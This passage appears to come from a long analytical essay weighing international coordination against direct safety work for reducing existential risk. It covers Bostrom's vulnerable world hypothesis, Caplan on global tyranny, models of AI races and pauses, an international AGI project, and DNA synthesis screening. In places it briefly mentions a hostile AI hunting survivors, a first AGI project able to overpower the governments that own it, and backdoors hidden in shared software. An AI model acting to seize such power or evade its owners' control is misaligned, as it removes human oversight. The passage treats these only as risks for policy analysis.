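Bostrom argues for coordination by ruling out the alternatives as general solutions. Stopping all invention would be close to impossible, and the resulting permanent stagnation would itself be an existential catastrophe. Slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones is worth trying, but it fails if destruction remains easier than defence. Secrecy fails once other scientists make the same discovery.

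Changing people's motives does little against Type 1 dangers. Bostrom guesses that halving the number of people willing to destroy civilisation would lower the risk by only 5% or 10%. Estimates of how many such people it would take to cause disaster are uncertain by several powers of ten. Halving the number of willing people changes it by only 0.3 of a power of ten, so it would prevent disaster in few of the possible cases. The remaining options are very effective policing within states and strong governance between them.

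In some cases this capacity would have to exist before the discovery. One of his examples is a pathogen that could kill billions and that five moderately skilled people could make in a year. He expects civilisation would probably fall within a few years of such an invention. A treaty that took seven years to come into force would be too late, even if governments began negotiating the day they learned of the discovery.

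Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. The hypothesis also doesn't specify when humanity would draw a black ball. If that won't happen for five centuries, the risk is a weak reason to build institutions now, since they may well not survive until then. Coordination wouldn't prevent Type 0 disasters, because Bostrom defines them as cases in which even well-coordinated decision-makers would go ahead.

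The sharpest criticism of Bostrom's argument concerns the loss of freedom, since the policing he describes could amount to worldwide surveillance and might enable tyranny. *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, an essay on LessWrong, disputes the implication that, because liberty speeds up dangerous inventions, strict political control is more desirable than people had thought. When the essay appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum, a commenter replied that Bostrom presents this as only one consideration, whose strength depends on how likely the hypothesis is, and that he accepts that strict control has serious drawbacks. The author conceded some loose wording but still rejected the narrower claim.

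A funder with ten million dollars faces a more practical difficulty, the scale of the remedy. According to the hypothesis, civilisation is safe only if it *sufficiently* leaves its present condition, so a small improvement in global governance might achieve nothing. Bostrom's reasoning about motives suggests that a small improvement could still help. If nobody knows how much governance a future danger will require, each improvement is enough for a few more of the possible dangers, though a small one covers only a small share of them. Bostrom also recommends cheaper and more limited measures, such as restricting DNA synthesis to a few closely monitored providers, which would protect against several biological dangers without transforming world politics.

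### General-purpose protection without coordination

Protection against unknown risks doesn't always require states to cooperate. In *Existential risks*, Jebari (2015) considers extinction events that nobody foresees. Standard decision theory starts from a fixed list of possible outcomes, so it can't properly handle an outcome that isn't on it. He draws on engineering, where designers add safety barriers that work whatever goes wrong. A ship's watertight compartments, for example, limit flooding regardless of what made the hole.

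His proposed barrier is a set of isolated, self-sufficient, permanently occupied underground refuges. One country could build such a refuge alone, so building one counts as direct work even though it guards against many risks.

Refuges might help against engineered pandemics, unforeseen risks, nuclear war and environmental damage, which together account for about 7 percentage points of existential risk on Ord's figures. An agreement with a 9% chance of cutting every risk by 5% lowers total risk by about 0.085 points. Refuges would match that reduction if they saved humanity in 1.2% of those catastrophes. They would do little against a hostile AI that could search for survivors, or against a permanent tyranny.

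Greaves and Tarsney suggest another general-purpose approach, improving foresight by training more professional forecasters and using their predictions. Earlier warning could reveal an unknown risk while there is still time for specific research or a treaty. Ten years' notice of a dangerous technology would have been enough for four of the five treaties at the start of this section, compared with one for three years' notice.

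## How coordination can raise risk

An agreement can arrive in time, hold for decades and still do harm. The break-even formula has so far treated a successful agreement as purely beneficial. To correct this, let L be the extra existential risk that a successful agreement creates. The expected reduction in total risk is then p × (c × R − L), and direct work does better when:

d > p × (c − L/R) / s

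Suppose coordination has a 20% chance of cutting every risk by 5%, while safety research would cut AI risk by 1.5%. On Ord's figures, coordination lowers total risk by 0.19 percentage points and research lowers it by 0.15, so coordination is better. Now suppose a successful agreement would also have a 1 in 200 chance of ending in permanent worldwide tyranny. That adds 0.5 points of risk in the 20% of cases where the agreement succeeds, or 0.1 points on average. Coordination's net reduction falls to 0.09 points, so research is better. Any chance of tyranny above 1 in 500 makes research better, and a chance of 1 in 100 makes the agreement slightly worse than doing nothing.

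Total risk no longer cancels out of the formula, so the result depends on whether the world is as dangerous as Ord believes. If all his estimates are ten times too high, even a 1 in 1,000 chance of tyranny outweighs the benefit of cutting every risk by 5%. His table already includes lasting dystopias, so L should cover only the danger that the agreement adds.

### Permanent oppression

The economist Bryan Caplan described this danger in a chapter of Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008). Totalitarian rule was very secure under Stalin and Mao, even while millions starved. It softened when their successors became unwilling to keep sacrificing lives and wealth to maintain it. Caplan thinks they lost faith mainly because senior officials could see that people in freer countries were richer and happier. A regime could cut itself off from the world, but it would then stagnate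 and fall behind rivals who might one day overthrow it.

A totalitarian world government would avoid two problems that other totalitarian governments face, because its officials would have no better-off neighbours to envy and it could stagnate without falling behind other countries. Caplan estimated a 5% chance that such a government will emerge within a thousand years and last at least another thousand. His estimate was 0.1% if the number of countries doesn't fall, and 25% if it falls to one.

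He puts relatively little weight on surveillance, because jailing a few thousand dissidents a year was enough to keep the Soviet population afraid. In his account, the regimes' main weakness was that secret doubters could rise through the party. Brain scans or genetic tests that exposed these doubters would therefore do more than better surveillance to make tyranny permanent, as would drugs that kept a dictator alive.

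Bostrom accepts much of this, although his vulnerable world hypothesis supports both strong policing and global governance. He warns that a world government would be a single point of failure, and that a tyrant could later take over a surveillance system built with good intentions. But he also argues that a careful system built in calm times might make tyranny less likely if it kept frightened governments from building a harsher one in a crisis. In correspondence with Caplan, he suggested that a democratic world government might protect people from a totalitarian one better than the present arrangement does. Caplan replied that any world government would begin democratically, and that the danger was what it might become.

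Caplan's figures cover a thousand years, so they can't be compared directly with Ord's estimates for a single century. Suppose other existential risks stay at 1 in 6 per century. If the number of countries doesn't fall, humanity has about a 16% chance of getting through ten centuries without an existential catastrophe or a lasting tyranny. A world government would match this, despite its 25% chance of tyranny, if it cut the other risks by about 15% in every century. If the other risks instead fall to 1 in 1,000 per century after this one, humanity's chance is 82.5% without a world government and at most 75% with one. The case for accepting a world government's risk of tyranny therefore depends on expecting many more dangerous centuries. Caplan concedes that a small chance of totalitarianism is the lesser evil if humanity is doomed without decisive action, but he thinks people have usually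 overestimated the need for drastic measures.

Very few agreements come close to world government. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Why We Don't Need World Government to Solve the World's Problems* points out that a few major powers produce most greenhouse emissions, so an agreement among them could cut emissions sharply. On Caplan's numbers, a treaty that leaves its members independent carries little danger. He worries more about a gradual slide into world government, in which governments tire of negotiating one treaty at a time, create an agency with power over the whole environment, and then find that it runs much of their domestic policy. Even so, he wrote on Econlib (2008) that he had never lost a night's sleep over the possibility.

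### Shared mistakes

Competition between governments also helps people learn which policies work. If every country follows the same safety standard, nobody can compare it with an alternative, and a flaw in it affects everyone. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) predicts that a global body would struggle to keep its AI standards up to date because the technology changes quickly. It also predicts that an international scientific commission on AI would have to resist attempts to politicise its work.

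Whether a shared standard raises or lowers risk depends on whether one country's failure is enough to cause disaster. Suppose each of five countries adopts a standard that has a 10% chance of containing a fatal flaw. If a failure in any one country would destroy everybody, five independent standards give a 41% chance of disaster, while a single shared standard gives 10%. But if humanity survives as long as one country's standard is sound, the chance of disaster is only 1 in 100,000 with five independent standards and still 10% with a shared one.

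Common rules suit dangers that can spread from a single careless laboratory. Refuges and food reserves are safer if countries design them differently. Pooling expertise might produce a better standard than any country would write alone, but a shared standard for refuges or reserves would have to be almost perfect to be safer than five independent designs.

### Restraint that helps the reckless

Agreements often cover only some of the competitors. The AI firms in one country might slow down together while a rival country keeps racing. Gan examines this case in the two-country model, with a leader that restrains itself and a follower that doesn't. One rule caps the leader's monthly risk, and another makes its researchers work with a model several months older than its newest. Without the follower, the cap would lower the leader's risk of catastrophe from 75% to 65%, and the older-model rule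 would lower it to 68%. But when the follower is racing, both rules increase the risk to the world.

| Leader's policy | Global risk | Share from leader | Share from follower | Global risk if both countries finish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 80% | 67 points | 13 points | 99% |
| Monthly cap on risk | 97% | 49 points | 47 points | 99% |
| Research with an older model | 87% | 51 points | 36 points | 97% |
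| 25% of computing power for safety, taken from customers | 57% | 41 points | 16 points | 99% |
| 5% for capability research, 25% for safety | 41% | 11 points | 31 points | 86% |

The two harmful rules slow the leader mainly near the end of the takeoff, when its systems are most capable and the monthly hazard is highest. The follower then almost catches up, and the world faces two very dangerous projects at once. Limiting capability research to 5% of computing power throughout the takeoff works much better because it spreads the delay more evenly. Moving computing power from customers to safety research does not reduce the leader's lead.

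In the last column, the danger continues until both countries finish. Neither rule raises the risk in that case, but only because racing is already almost certain to end in catastrophe.

An agreement among one country's firms can still fail if it is too strict. The common rule that cut risk to 6% in the model of competing labs would let a foreign follower overtake the leader after about 13.6 months. The simplest remedy is a treaty that also binds the foreign rival. A country that wants to slow down alone can gain some time by guarding its methods. If the leader halved the rate at which its methods spread, the longest pause it could take without being overtaken would rise from 12 months to about 15, and the risk would fall from 29% to 18%.

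### False confidence and lapsed pauses

A weak agreement may persuade governments that they have dealt with a problem when they have not. In Gan's model, a promise to detect cheating within a year is good enough only at the start of a pause. If the follower began cheating a year into the pause, it would need only 8.6 months to catch up, so inspectors who found the project after ten months would meet their target but be too late. The time allowed for detection would have to get shorter as the pause went on.

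A weak treaty can also use up the political will for a stronger one. Suppose a weak biosecurity treaty has a 60% chance of agreement and would cut pandemic risk by 2%, while a strong one has a 20% chance and would cut it by 15%. The expected cuts are 1.2% and 3%, so if governments will negotiate only one treaty, pursuing the weak one gives up more than half of the expected benefit. But a modest treaty can also make a stronger one easier to reach, as when governments turned the Montreal Protocol's first limits into a ban. This is more likely if the first treaty includes regular reviews and a simple way to tighten its limits.

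A pause that lapses can end in a faster race. Computing power keeps growing during a pause in Gan's model, so each project has 16 times as much after two years. The formulas imply that a takeoff at full speed would then last about 6.5 months instead of 18. Without a pause, the leading country's risk of catastrophe, taken alone, would be about 75%. After a two-year pause, it would be about 28% if safety research had continued at its normal rate, but about 92% if researchers had learned nothing about safety, because they would have much less time to learn during the takeoff itself. (These figures are calculated from the model, and Gan doesn't report them.) The danger of a lapse is therefore a reason to fund safety research during the pause and to limit the growth of computing power, but not a good reason to avoid pausing.

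### When direct work does harm

Direct work can also create risk in ways other than risk compensation. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains an AI system on people's judgements of its answers. Researchers developed it partly to make systems behave as people want, but it also made the systems more capable. Bucknall and colleagues note that such side effects may sometimes be a reason not to do the research at all, even without a foreign partner. Joint research may also help a rival more than it helps the country sharing its work, or let a partner hide a backdoor in shared software.

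Publishing findings can also raise risk. Tests of whether an AI system could help someone make a biological weapon may reveal information useful to anyone trying to make one. Suppose a vaccine project makes an engineered pandemic 5% less likely to cause an existential catastrophe, but its published methods make such a pandemic 10% more likely to begin. The risk becomes 0.95 × 1.10 = 1.045 times what it was, a 4.5% increase even though the project succeeded. Supporters of open publication reply that it lets more scientists work on countermeasures. This argument is weaker when a countermeasure takes years to develop and the weapon takes weeks.

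A defence can also look like preparation for an attack. If a country vaccinates its soldiers against a disease that exists only in laboratories, its rivals may suspect that it plans to release the disease. The United States and the Soviet Union limited missile defences in 1972 partly because a country that could block retaliation might be more willing to strike first. But some protective technology is safe to share. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for locks that prevent the unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon. Bucknall and colleagues explain that the early locks were simple enough to describe without revealing anything sensitive about the weapons.

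A planner should subtract these harms from d, just as L reduces the value of coordination. The harms are probably much smaller than the benefit for most direct work, and a careful funder can avoid the worst projects. Most narrow treaties are also unlikely to create much new risk. The largest harms come from research that makes mass destruction easier and from institutions powerful enough to rule everyone.

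### Safeguards and their costs

The most obvious protection against an overbearing institution is to give it a narrow task. An inspectorate that can only count chips has little power to oppress anyone. Bucknall and colleagues consider shared technical protocols and methods of verifying agreements especially suitable for cooperation between rivals. But a narrow agreement does not address most risks, which lowers c. It may also miss dangers that appear after negotiators settle the text, and Ho and colleagues expect it would be difficult to keep an AI body's mandate suited to current risks.

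A sunset clause ends an agreement on a fixed date unless its members renew it. If a treaty needs renewal every five years and has an 80% chance of renewal each time, it has only a 51% chance of lasting twenty years, and a race could restart at each expiry date. The clause protects against tyranny only while members are strong enough to refuse renewal, so it works better against an institution that has become useless than against one that has seized power.

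Divided control means several independent bodies must approve an action. Bostrom suggests a similar rule for surveillance, under which information would be available only when several parties give permission. The next table assumes each body has a 10% chance of falling under the control of people who would abuse its powers, and a 90% chance of approving action in a real emergency.

| Who must approve | Chance of abuse | Chance of acting in an emergency |
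|---|---|---|
| One body | 10% | 90% |
| All three bodies | 0.1% | 73% |
| Any two of three | 2.8% | 97% |

Requiring all three bodies to approve an action almost eliminates abuse, but it blocks more than a quarter of necessary actions. Requiring only two approvals allows less abuse and blocks fewer necessary actions than relying on a single body. These figures assume that the bodies decide independently. If one ideology or frightening event would sway all three, dividing control does little except cause delay.

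Published criteria for ending an agreement make it harder for officials to extend emergency powers indefinitely, and make members less likely to leave over disagreements about when the limits should end. But as Finke pointed out, criteria that everyone can verify tend to measure safety poorly. Lifting the limits in stages would make a sudden race less likely, but would keep some restrictions in place after they stopped being useful.

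### An international AGI project

The philosopher William MacAskill combines several of these safeguards in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). Countries would together build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that can do roughly any intellectual work that people can. Every country that supplied more than 1% of the investment would be represented on a board and vote in proportion to its stake. The project would also try to avoid locking in major decisions. MacAskill describes the proposal as work in progress and doesn't plan to develop it further.

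Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* attributes most of the project's expected benefit to two features. The project would have a monopoly on developing AGI, either by law or in practice, which would end the race. It would also make it harder for the leading country to slide into dictatorship, presumably because that country's government would no longer control the technology alone. This shared control would offset some of the power that the monopoly creates.

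Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* presents Intelsat, the international organisation that built the global satellite communications network, as evidence that countries can build a strategically important technology together. Member states governed it, with votes based on how much each used the system. A private company set up by the American government managed it for its first 15 years, so the United States could share ownership without having a committee slow the work. In an AGI project, votes based on investment would protect smaller members only if no country supplied most of the money.

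*Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?*, by other researchers at Forethought, concludes that merging Western projects would probably do more harm than good because it would concentrate power, though it calls this conclusion very uncertain. MacAskill's question is different, since a merger within one alliance could leave a foreign rival racing and give the alliance's leader more control. But the concern about concentrated power applies to both.

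The safeguards might also stop working once the project succeeded. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* argues that if AI progress became fast enough, the first project to build AGI could determine what happened next and could choose whether to hand power back. Votes on a board would then matter only if members could still enforce them. Intelsat's members didn't face this problem because a satellite network couldn't overpower the governments that owned it. Caplan, however, thought it highly implausible that a country could keep a technological breakthrough to itself long enough to dominate the world.

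Members of an AGI project could keep some control by spreading its chips across several countries, each able to switch off its own share. This would probably slow the project, and any member could hold up the work by threatening to withdraw its chips. A slower project would also give a country outside the agreement more time to catch up.

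## Comparing costs and dividing effort

The break-even formula compares projects that cost the same, but real projects rarely do. If an agreement would lower total risk by 0.2 percentage points for $400 million and a research programme would lower it by 0.1 points for $50 million, the agreement would lower risk more in total, but the research would lower it four times as much per dollar.

People who choose between causes often estimate the good an extra dollar would do by multiplying three factors. *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* defines importance as the good done by solving 1% of a problem, tractability as the percentage of the problem that a 1% increase in resources would solve, and neglectedness as the percentage by which an extra dollar increases resources. Multiplying the three cancels the percentages and leaves the good done per extra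 dollar.

Extra money can do more good on a less important problem if that problem has much less funding. For example, $100,000 adds 0.01% to a field that has $1 billion and 1% to a field that has $10 million. If the larger field's problem is 20 times as important and both are equally tractable, the money still does five times as much good in the smaller field.

Neglect can also be a sign that a field has little to offer. *Is neglectedness a strong predictor of marginal impact?* points out that if other funders share one's values, they will have put more money where it does more good. In the extreme case, the size of a field does not predict how much good the next dollar will do. A funder who finds almost nobody paying for a kind of diplomacy should ask whether others overlooked it or tried it and gave up.

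### The $250 billion estimate

Millett and Snyder-Beattie (2017), in *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, made the estimate that Thorstad later criticised. They started from a World Bank estimate that bringing every country's human and animal health systems up to minimum international standards would cost $1.9 billion to $3.4 billion a year for five years. They put the cost of a century of this protection at about $250 billion, assuming that upkeep would be cheaper than the initial work but that the systems would need occasional upgrades.

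The World Bank suggested that these improvements would prevent at least 20% of pandemics. Millett and Snyder-Beattie assumed they would cut existential risk from biological weapons by only 1%, because anyone designing a pathogen to cause extinction would probably make it able to defeat medical countermeasures. No trial or historical comparison supports the 1% figure.

To find the cost per year of life saved, they divided the programme's cost by the number of catastrophes expected in a century, the years of life that each would destroy and the proportional cut in risk. They took the loss from extinction to be about 10¹⁶ years of life, roughly what 10 billion people would live through in a million years. With a 2% risk of extinction, the calculation is:

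$250 billion / (0.02 × 10¹⁶ × 0.01) = $0.125

They repeated it with three methods of estimating the risk.

| Method | Extinction risk per century | Cost per year of life saved |
|---|---|---|
| Survey of participants at a 2008 conference | 0.05% to 2% | $0.125 to $5 |
| Risk of laboratory outbreaks, assuming 1 in 10,000 would be existential | 0.00016% to 0.008% | $31 to $1,600 |
| Extrapolation from deaths in past wars and terrorist attacks | 0.005% to 0.014% | $18 to $50 |

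Coordination on the same risk looks cheap by comparison. In 2017 the support unit of the Biological Weapons Convention had three staff and cost less than $1 million a year, while the organisation that enforces the ban on chemical weapons had a budget of about $77 million and more than 450 posts. A body of that size for biological weapons would cost roughly $7.7 billion over a century, and would match the health programme per dollar if it cut biological risk by 0.03%. States would have to agree to give it real powers, but most of the money would be spent only if they did, so a failed negotiation would waste far less than $7.7 billion.

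### The price of a hotline

A crisis hotline is a direct link between governments that their leaders can use to prevent or limit a war. Existing hotlines might fail in a nuclear war, when leaders would need them most. Christian Ruhl estimated the value of a more robust hotline in *Call me, maybe?*, a study for Founders Pledge, which advises entrepreneurs on their giving.

Ruhl's illustration assumes a 1% chance of nuclear war each year. Four in five such wars would stay limited and kill a million people, while one in five would escalate and kill a billion. If a robust hotline prevented 1 in 1,000 escalations, the chance of escalation would fall from 20% to 19.98%, and the expected saving would be:

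0.01 × 0.0002 × 999 million ≈ 2,000 lives a year

Ruhl puts the cost of a large technical project at $10 million but doesn't calculate a cost per life. If the hotline worked for ten years at no further cost, the cost per life would be $500. Ord estimates the existential risk from nuclear war at 1 in 1,000 per century, or about 1 in 10,000 per decade, so preventing 1 in 1,000 escalations for a decade would lower existential risk by 0.00001 percentage points. At $10 million, that is $10 billion for each 0.01 percentage points. On Ord's estimate for engineered pandemics, the health programme costs $75 billion for the same reduction.

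The hotline's advantage disappears when the chance of failure is included. About 10% of the grants in an American programme for high-risk research led to the intended breakthrough. Washington and Moscow have publicly upgraded their hotline three times in 59 years, which implies about a 40% chance of an upgrade in any decade. Multiplying the two percentages gives a 4% chance of success, which raises the hotline's cost to $250 billion per 0.01 points, more than three times that of the health programme.

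Even the direction of the effect is uncertain. Leaders who know that they may lose contact might be more reluctant to escalate, so a robust link could remove a deterrent. Hotlines also don't help if nobody answers, as in 2001, when Chinese leaders didn't respond to repeated American calls after a Chinese fighter collided with an American spy plane. But Lawfare describes a reported case in 2020 in which the American military used its line to China to calm fears of a surprise attack.

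The pairs of rivals most likely to fight a devastating war already have hotlines, so *Call me, maybe?* gives new ones a low priority. It recommends first finding out whether hotlines work and why China doesn't answer. One way to test hotlines is to run crisis simulations in which researchers randomly give some teams a working link and others none. Each simulation would cost $25,000 to $50,000, so the money for the technical project would pay for at least 200. Spending a tenth of that money on simulations first seems sensible, because the project might turn out to be useless or harmful.

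### Why the estimates vary so much

The highest risk in Millett and Snyder-Beattie's table is 12,500 times the lowest, and the cost per year of life varies by the same factor. The weight given to future people matters almost as much. Discounting the future at 5% a year raises the cost in the table's first row from between $0.125 and $5 to between $1,300 and $52,000. The assumed effect of each project is also a guess. If better health systems would cut extinction risk by only 0.1%, every cost would be ten times higher.

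Estimates also differ in whose spending they include. Ruhl's $10 million is what a donor might pay to develop the technology, whereas the $250 billion is the total cost of a worldwide programme. If a donor paid for unofficial talks between experts from rival countries, and the talks exposed a weakness in nuclear communications, governments might spend billions fixing it. Crediting the donor with the whole benefit would make coordination look almost free. A fairer calculation would include the governments' spending, because that money had other uses, and credit the donor only with making the repair more likely.

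Money is an especially poor measure of political work because the scarcest inputs are often trust, access and a leader's willingness to accept criticism at home. A concession on inspections may require almost no money but lose a government a great deal of political support. Extra funding can't bring about a meeting that one side refuses to attend, but it can pay for contacts that continue despite such refusals. A commenter on Ruhl's work observed that if many officials know their counterparts abroad, they can explain what a leader really meant even when the leaders have stopped speaking. Governments may find it more useful to compare options by the effect of a year of a senior negotiator's time than by the effect of a million dollars.

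### Current funding

Philanthropic spending on AI safety is growing very quickly. The *AI safety funder bulletin* lists what 13 funders gave in 2025 and expect to give in 2026.

| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409 million | $1 billion |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250 million |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $200 million |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million |
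| All 13 listed funders | About $570 million | About $1.85 billion |

The totals count some money twice because some of these funders give to one another. They also include policy work, so they overstate spending on technical research. But they leave out spending by AI companies and governments, two funders have no figure for 2025, and the Coefficient Giving figure for that year covers only public grants.

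Nobody seems to publish a comparable total for coordination. The forum contributor who made the 1-in-20 estimate added up the budgets, mostly for 2017 to 2019, of eight organisations that worked at least partly on cooperation over AI or pandemics. The total was $57 million a year, which the contributor doubled to allow for related work elsewhere. Individual grants are often small. The Packard Foundation's *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute* page lists $300,000 in 2025 and $150,000 in 2026 for the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which bring together leading scientists from different countries. Ruhl found only seven grants since 2012 that were even loosely related to nuclear communications, worth $2.7 million altogether.

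Philanthropic spending makes global coordination look more neglected than it is, because governments pay for most diplomacy. But few diplomats work mainly on existential risk, so there is probably still much less relevant coordination work than safety research.

### Dividing a budget

When returns diminish, money is best divided so that the next dollar would do as much good in either field. If it would do more in one, the funder should move money there until the difference disappears.

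The researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt argues that the benefits of a field with many different problems tend to rise with the logarithm of its resources. People solve the cheapest problems first, so each doubling of resources brings the same gain. If a field has R dollars and its benefit is k × ln(R), the next dollar adds about k/R.

Suppose the world spends $1 billion a year on direct work and $100 million on coordination. Each doubling of direct work lowers total existential risk by 0.2 percentage points, and each doubling of coordination lowers it by 0.1 points. The next dollar does equally well in both when:

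0.2 / direct spending = 0.1 / coordination spending

Direct work should therefore receive twice as much in total as coordination. Since it now receives ten times as much, the first $400 million of new money should all go to coordination, which brings it to $500 million. After that, a funder should give $2 to direct work for every $1 to coordination. The next table compares the expected results of four ways to divide $700 million of new money.

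| New money for direct work | New money for coordination | Fall in total risk |
|---|---|---|
| $700 million | $0 | 0.153 points |
| $0 | $700 million | 0.300 points |
| $350 million | $350 million | 0.304 points |
| $200 million | $500 million | 0.311 points |

The last three rows are nearly equal, so a funder who gives a good share to the smaller field doesn't need to find the exact optimum. A foundation with only $10 million should put all of it into coordination, where it would do almost five times as much as it would in work on particular risks.

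The result depends on how much coordination reduces risk. If each doubling of spending on coordination lowered risk by less than 0.02 points, the first dollar should go to direct work, even though that field is ten times as large. Given the record of past treaties, a value that low is quite possible.

Returns may not be logarithmic either. Cotton-Barratt expects higher than logarithmic returns in very new fields and lower ones in mature fields. Cotton-Barratt also finds that expected returns are often roughly logarithmic for a single problem of unknown difficulty, not just for a field with many problems. Half a treaty may achieve nothing, for example, but if nobody knows how much effort the treaty needs, each extra dollar has some chance of completing it. *Pareto-Distributed Opportunities Imply Isoelastic Utility* notes that the funder Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, assumes logarithmic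 returns by default but has modelled grants to global health charities with returns that diminish more slowly. Under that model, making a field ten times as large cuts the value of the next dollar by a factor of 2.4 rather than 10, so neglect matters much less.

### When one kind of work replaces the other

So far we have assumed that each field's returns depend only on its own spending, but success in one field can change the value of work in the other. *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, 2020) describes three layers of protection. Prevention stops a catastrophe from starting, response stops it from becoming global, and resilience keeps some people alive if it does.

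Extinction happens only if all three layers fail, so its probability is the product of their failure rates. Success in one layer therefore leaves less risk for the others to remove, as in Shulman and Thornley's pathogen example. An agreement that halves the failures of prevention also halves the absolute reduction in risk from a vaccine platform that improves response, and vice versa, so the two are substitutes.

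This is a reason to move some effort to a different risk after a success, but it doesn't favour one layer over another. According to the EA Forum's *Defense in depth* entry, halving any layer's failure rate halves the total risk, whatever that rate is. A funder should therefore look for the layer that is cheapest to halve. With diminishing returns, that will often be a layer others have neglected.

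An agreement that provides more time makes safety research more valuable when researchers can use the extra years. Suppose AI risk starts at 10% and halves with every 100 units of safety research.

| Research per year | AI arrives in 5 years | AI arrives in 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| 10 units | 7.1% | 5% |
| 20 units | 5% | 2.5% |

Doubling the research rate lowers the risk by 2.1 points if AI arrives in five years and by 2.5 points if an agreement delays it to ten. Faster research and delay are therefore complements, and a funder who can afford only one should look for someone else to pay for the other. They become substitutes when research is nearly finished. If researchers were already going to complete 200 units, doubling either their rate or their time would remove three-quarters of the remaining risk, leaving little for the other to remove.

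### Work that serves both

Some projects help negotiators and researchers at once. If scientists from rival countries agree on which tests reveal a dangerous AI system, laboratories know what to study and governments have a standard to write into a treaty. Monitoring tools that detect forbidden behaviour in an AI system can also help both inspectors and the company that built it.

Rivals have done such work before. In the Joint Verification Experiment, the United States and the Soviet Union worked together on ways to verify nuclear agreements, and Bucknall and colleagues credit it with helping arms control progress. Researchers in the United States and China already collaborate with each other more than researchers in any other two countries do. Since 2017, American AI safety researchers have had more co-authors from China than from any other foreign country, although most American AI safety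 research has no foreign co-author.

Shared projects can be slow. The international fusion project ITER, which pools the money and expertise of rival powers, is nine years behind schedule, and private companies may overtake it. But a joint project can be the better choice even if it is neither the best research project nor the best coordination project. If those two are equally valuable, a joint project that provides 60% of the value of each for the same cost is more valuable than either one.

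### When to move effort

The best division will change, and a funder can decide in advance what evidence would justify a shift.

| Observation | Where effort should move | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Spending on research triples while spending on coordination stays flat | Coordination | With logarithmic returns, the next research dollar is worth a third as much |
| Strong research proposals go unfunded | Direct work | The field still has cheap opportunities |
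| A safety method works, but some developers won't use it | Coordination | The remaining danger comes from those developers |
| Inspectors reliably find hidden sites in trials | Coordination | An agreement is more likely to work |
| A major power cancels talks and rejects inspections | Direct work and unofficial contacts | A formal agreement is less likely |
| A scare makes leaders willing to negotiate | Coordination, quickly | The opportunity may not last |
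| Governments start paying for work that donors supported | Whatever remains unfunded | The donor's next dollar adds less |

The first of these may already be happening in AI safety, if the forecasts for 2026 are right. Even so, redirecting new money is usually better than cancelling existing grants. Experts who leave a field when a large funder withdraws, as happened in nuclear security, may not be available when the evidence changes again.

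## Working it through: engineered pandemics

An engineered pandemic is an outbreak of a pathogen that someone has built or deliberately altered. By Ord's estimates, engineered pandemics account for 17.5% of total existential risk. One can cause an existential catastrophe only if someone gains the ability to make such a pathogen, someone releases it (by malice or accident), officials notice too late, and protection then fails almost everywhere. The table shows how much one country can do alone at each of these stages.

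| Stage | What one country can do alone | Who benefits | What depends on others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acquiring the ability | Make its DNA suppliers check orders | Everyone, a little | Buyers can order abroad |
| Making and releasing a pathogen | Supervise its own laboratories | Everyone | Laboratories abroad |
| Early detection | Sequence its own waste water and air | Mostly itself | Warning before the pathogen arrives |
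| Protection | Store respirators, clean indoor air, prepare vaccines | Mostly itself, or everyone if it shares a vaccine | Delivery in countries with weak health systems |

Coordination matters most at the first two stages, and direct work matters most at the last two. This is why neither side won the earlier dispute over whether pandemics are a weakest-link risk.

### Screening DNA orders

Biologists often order DNA from companies that synthesize it from a sequence the customer sends. Researchers made poliovirus from synthetic DNA in 2002, and *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) describes American screening as a series of reactions that followed. A supplier that screens compares each order with a database of dangerous pathogens and toxins, and checks that the customer has a legitimate use for the DNA. If an order matches,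 a specialist reviews it and can refuse it. Synthesis supports only one of the two major steps in recreating a virus, according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Understanding and Implementing Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening Policies in the US*, so screening works best against people who have laboratory skills but lack the DNA.

A refused buyer can try another supplier. Suppose suppliers with 80% of the market screen orders and catch 90% of the dangerous ones. If malicious buyers choose suppliers at random, screening stops 72% of them. If half of them look for a supplier that doesn't screen, it stops only 36%, and if all of them do, it stops none. Screening also costs money and delays orders, so a careful supplier can lose customers to a careless one. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) reports that suppliers themselves support a legal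 requirement to screen, and this competition may be why.

Screening in the United States was voluntary until 5 November 2026, when the government issued a policy that requires federally funded researchers to buy synthetic DNA and benchtop synthesis machines from approved suppliers. The policy takes effect in stages over 340 days. In *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese news report, biosecurity experts mostly welcomed the policy but found large gaps. It doesn't cover privately funded buyers, other countries, or machines already in laboratories. It also exempts sequences shorter than 50 base pairs (the units of DNA), and Kevin Esvelt of MIT warned that a buyer could spread short orders over several suppliers. NIST, the agency responsible for standards, doesn't have enough money for the large amount of work it was given.

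The *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026*, which Senators Cotton and Klobuchar introduced in January 2026, would go further. According to AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech*, it would require every supplier that sells to American customers to screen orders, and would test suppliers by sending them suspicious ones. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* argues that Congress could close the gap in the November policy with such a law.

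The United Kingdom, the European Union and New Zealand have initiatives of their own. Hopkins thinks screening may spread around the world without a treaty, since foreign suppliers would have to screen to keep their American customers. That would make coordination much easier than it was for most weapons treaties. But a supplier could screen only its American orders, and one with no American customers could ignore the rule.

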